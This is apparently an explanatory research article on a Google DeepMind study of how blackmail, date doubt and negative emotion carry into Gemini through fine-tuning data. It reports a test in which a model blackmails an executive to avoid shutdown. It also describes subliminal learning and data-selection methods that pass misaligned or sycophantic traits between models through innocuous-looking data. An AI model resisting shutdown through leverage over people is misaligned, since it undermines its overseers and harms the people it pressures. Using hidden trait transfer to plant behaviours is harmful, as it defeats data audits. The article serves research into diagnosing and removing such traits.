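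The later training stages therefore seem to change little on these tests. The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining, and Google DeepMind credits the two together. Google DeepMind also doesn't extend the claim to other developers' models. One reader suggested that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning may just be weak, in which case other models could well give a different result.

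Some traits could still have come originally from reinforcement learning, if the model that wrote the fine-tuning responses learned them from its own rewards, as probably happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### The three traits

The blackmail test modifies one that Anthropic made. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the original scenario, in which an AI system monitors the email of a fictional company. An executive there is about to shut the system down, and the emails reveal that he is having an affair. The test's score is the share of runs that an LLM judge classifies as blackmail.

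The test for date confusion has Gemini summarize 800 documents dated 2026, and the judge checks its reasoning and answer for any sign that it doubts the year. The trait may not be very specific to Google's models. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a reader who quickly tested two of Google's open Gemma models reported that they doubted the date only a little more than a Qwen model did.

The third test adapts one from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), in which a model is repeatedly told that its answer is wrong and its negative emotion is rated from 0 to 10. In that paper, over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Google DeepMind uses the average rating for its version.

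### Seven explanations for why filtering fails

Google DeepMind lists seven reasons why a trait might persist after examples that show it are deleted. These reasons imply different results when another teacher, one without the trait, rewrites the responses to the same prompts.

| Explanation | Trait after another teacher rewrites the responses |
|---|---|
| Some examples show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch | fades |
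| The responses carry the trait in patterns unrelated to their meaning (subliminal learning) | fades |
| Some examples tell the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts a Gemini character it learned in pretraining | fades |
| The model infers a character from the responses as a whole, and that character has the trait | fades |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | stays |
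| The choice of prompts itself teaches the trait | stays |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would change it | stays |

The third and fourth explanations are forms of the persona selection model, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). This idea may also explain OLMo 3's habits. The sixth explanation is less familiar. For example, if every training prompt were a trick question, a model might become suspicious of all questions, even if its training responses were perfect.

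### Subliminal learning

The second explanation would be the most troubling for an investigator because the responsible examples would look harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in July 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. In their main experiment, they told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest, without the instruction about owls. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data and that each student model trained on 10,000 examples.

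When asked later, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). The preference also passed through computer code. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student give harmful answers, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

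In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) makes leftover meaning an even less likely explanation. In its experiment, a teacher with a favorite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference.

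#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mainly occurs when the teacher and student start from the same model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

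A simple case shows why. Let the student start at weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. If the matrix $J$ describes how the model's outputs on some prompts change with each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small gradient step that reduces half the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The component of this step toward the teacher has the sign of

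$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from a different model, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many other reasons and its weights would play different roles, so the argument wouldn't apply. Even when the two start from the same model, the theorem is about the weights as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

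Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference. The vector that makes a model favor cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way peculiar to that model. For example, adding OLMo 3's own trait vectors made OLMo 3 worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5 had written under the same traits.

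Skills can pass this way too, and again the teacher and student seem to need the same starting model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Training another copy of the original model on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron student, which comes from a different model family, reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, though it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

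But the requirement has exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of number experiments on small models and counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than every control student's. The last column gives the median increase among those students only.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
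|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models occurs, but it is usually tiny. It can occasionally be large, since the preference rose by 61 points in the strongest case with different initial weights and data order.

#### Which examples and tokens carry the trait

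Researchers have proposed several places where the signal could lie. Zur and colleagues suggested entangled tokens, where training that makes a certain number more likely also makes an unrelated word, such as "owl", more likely. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found the effect when they trained only on tokens without such a link. Schrodi's group instead pointed to a sparse set of *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding those positions from training eliminated the effect. This fits fairly well with Weckbecker and colleagues' finding that ranking tokens worked better than ranking whole sequences.

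However, some of the signal can be spread over the entire dataset. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher wrote each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Where frequencies carry the trait, no single example is responsible for it, so an investigator would learn very little from ranking the examples.

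For preference data, a method called Logit-Linear Selection can score single pairs for a hidden trait. It measures how much an instruction $s$ that describes the trait makes a model favor the accepted response $y_w$ over the rejected response $y_l$:

$$w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}.$$

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on high-scoring pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on random pairs did. Text can evidently carry a trait between unrelated models, even if number lists rarely do.

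#### How stable the effect is

Subliminal learning depends heavily on training details. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers meant to pass on a preference for wolves, and varied the adapter's rank, which determines how many weights are trained. The model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. However, Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so it can occur without an adapter.

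The system prompt matters as much. The model trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves only 13% of the time when Nief and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt. Vo and colleagues saw the same effect in a chain of ten students, each trained on numbers from the one before. With the default prompt, the first student mentioned owls in 56% of its answers and the tenth in 21%. Without it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although their activations still leaned toward the original teachers'.

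### Exchanging one teacher's responses for another's

To narrow down the seven explanations, Google DeepMind compared a fine-tuning pipeline that produces a model with the traits to one that doesn't, a method it calls *post-training diffing*. Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned on Gemini's data, has all three traits, while OLMo 3, fine-tuned on its own data, scores low on them. The contrast is weaker than it looks for blackmail, because OLMo 3 almost never recognizes that the emails give it a chance to blackmail someone.

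The team drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and kept them fixed. They then prepared four sets of responses:

- the original ones from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1
- new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro
- new ones from Kimi K2.5
- new ones from GLM 5.1

They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately and measured the three traits.

The student still engaged in blackmail and doubted the date when fine-tuned on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared when it was fine-tuned on OLMo 3's original responses, and the results with Kimi and GLM confirmed that the teacher matters. The prompts were the same every time, so the responses must have caused the difference. This rules out the last explanation in the table for these two traits, since some fine-tuning data did remove them. It also rules out the idea that they depend on something peculiar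 to Gemini's own prompts.

The result counts against subliminal learning as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights, and traits rarely pass strongly through unrelated data between such models. The students' scores rose and fell with their teachers' but didn't match them. The students doubted the date less and engaged in blackmail more.

I put more weight on the first argument than the second, because a student can differ from its teacher in many ways that affect a test score.

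The case against subliminal learning also applies mainly to its strict form, in which the data are unrelated to the trait. These responses are ordinary text, and text selected with Logit-Linear Selection can transfer traits between unrelated models. Gemini's wording could still contain faint cues that any model could pick up, but that possibility is hard to distinguish from the first explanation, that a filter misses mild examples of the trait.

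### Exchanging only some of the responses

The team next mixed the two sets of responses, using Gemini's for a random share of the prompts and OLMo 3's for the rest. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail rate was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini responses seemed to be enough to produce the behavior.

They then chose subsets that might matter. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 for which either response involved role-play. Each subset got four training runs:

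| Responses to the other prompts | What happened to the subset | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3's | got Gemini's responses | appeared |
| OLMo 3's | dropped | almost no effect |
| Gemini's | got OLMo 3's responses | disappeared |
| Gemini's | dropped | almost no effect |

The responses to 5% to 7% of the prompts largely determined whether the model had the trait, yet deleting those prompts had almost no effect. For date confusion, the random mixtures serve as a control. Exchanging 734 random responses out of 10,000 should shift the trait only about 7% as much as exchanging all of them.

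#### Why deletion hides the cause

A toy calculation can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a model's tendency to doubt the date is a weighted average of what its training responses teach, and that responses about dates count most:

$$T=\frac{w_S\,s+w_R\,r}{w_S+w_R}.$$

Here $s$ is how strongly the date-related responses teach doubt, $r$ is how strongly all the other responses teach it, and $w_S=9$ and $w_R=1$ are their weights. Suppose the value is 1 for Gemini's date-related responses, 0.8 for its other responses, and 0 for all of OLMo 3's responses. Gemini's other responses get 0.8 because their general manner suggests a skeptical character.

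| Other responses | Date-related responses | Tendency to doubt the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | 0.98 |
| Gemini's | dropped | 0.80 |
| Gemini's | OLMo 3's | 0.08 |
| OLMo 3's | Gemini's | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3's | dropped | 0 |

Without the date-related examples, the model generalizes from the rest of Gemini's responses, which lead to the same behavior. Replacing those examples' responses with OLMo 3's instead gives the model examples of accepting the date. An influence function would also miss the date-related examples, because doubling their weight only raises the average from 0.98 to 0.99.

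Google DeepMind describes the real result similarly, saying that neighboring behavior "leaks in" when examples are removed. It can't tell whether this comes from a character the model has inferred or just from milder versions of the behavior.

Replacing responses rather than removing them also lets an investigator change most of the dataset without making the model overfit the few examples that would otherwise remain. Google DeepMind compares this to activation patching, in which researchers study a model's internals by replacing its activations with those from another prompt instead of setting them to zero.

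But the exchange also teaches the model something new, as Luo and colleagues' rewritten responses did. Google DeepMind calls the two subsets necessary and sufficient. They are close to sufficient, because the trait appears when Gemini answers these prompts and OLMo 3 answers the rest. They aren't necessary in the sense of the flattery example, because the trait remains without them. The exchange identified the part of the data where changing the responses has the most effect. A developer can repair the model by having another teacher answer just those prompts, but should check that the new teacher doesn't introduce other unwanted traits.

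### Blackmail from refusals

The team also swapped the teachers' responses to three sets of prompts: 210 that either teacher refused, the 89 of those that came from a safety collection called WildGuardMix, and 2,327 for which a response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. None of these swaps affected date confusion more than a random swap of the same size would, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, under 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

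It is odd that refusals would encourage blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that many different subsets of Gemini's responses can cause the behavior. If so, the 540 role-play prompts may be less distinctive than they appear. The team thinks Gemini tends to play along with a scenario and that the student learns this tendency from the role-play responses. Noise could also explain part of the pattern, because the blackmail scores fluctuated even in the random mixtures. Repeating the run several times with 89 random Gemini responses would show whether the refusals matter.

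The choice of subsets is another weakness. The team chose WildGuardMix based on an earlier experiment but guessed which other prompts might matter, so they may have missed a better subset. Google DeepMind presents the study as an informal update with preliminary results.

Anthropic traces blackmail in its own models to pretraining instead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude 4's safety training was mostly chat and didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own, so Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result fits their account, but reducing a behavior doesn't prove where it came from.

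### Negative emotion follows the prompts

Unlike the other two traits, negative emotion depended little on which teacher wrote the responses. It fell when Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo 3's prompts, so Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts seem to be part of the cause. They may leave open how to react to repeated criticism, or include frustrating tasks on which the teacher's responses show distress. Google DeepMind didn't pursue this further. Pretraining probably contributes too, because OLMo 3 scored much lower than Gemini after both had trained on the same data.

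The three traits respond to different changes, so they probably don't all come from a single "Gemini" character that the model either adopts or doesn't.

The team hasn't yet run the exchange on Gemini's own prompts. If another teacher's responses to those prompts removed the negative emotion, the original responses would be the cause. If it remained, the cause would be the prompts or pretraining. The experiment would also show whether the blackmail and date results hold for Gemini's actual training data. So far, those results show only that Gemini's responses to OLMo 3's prompts can pass on these traits.
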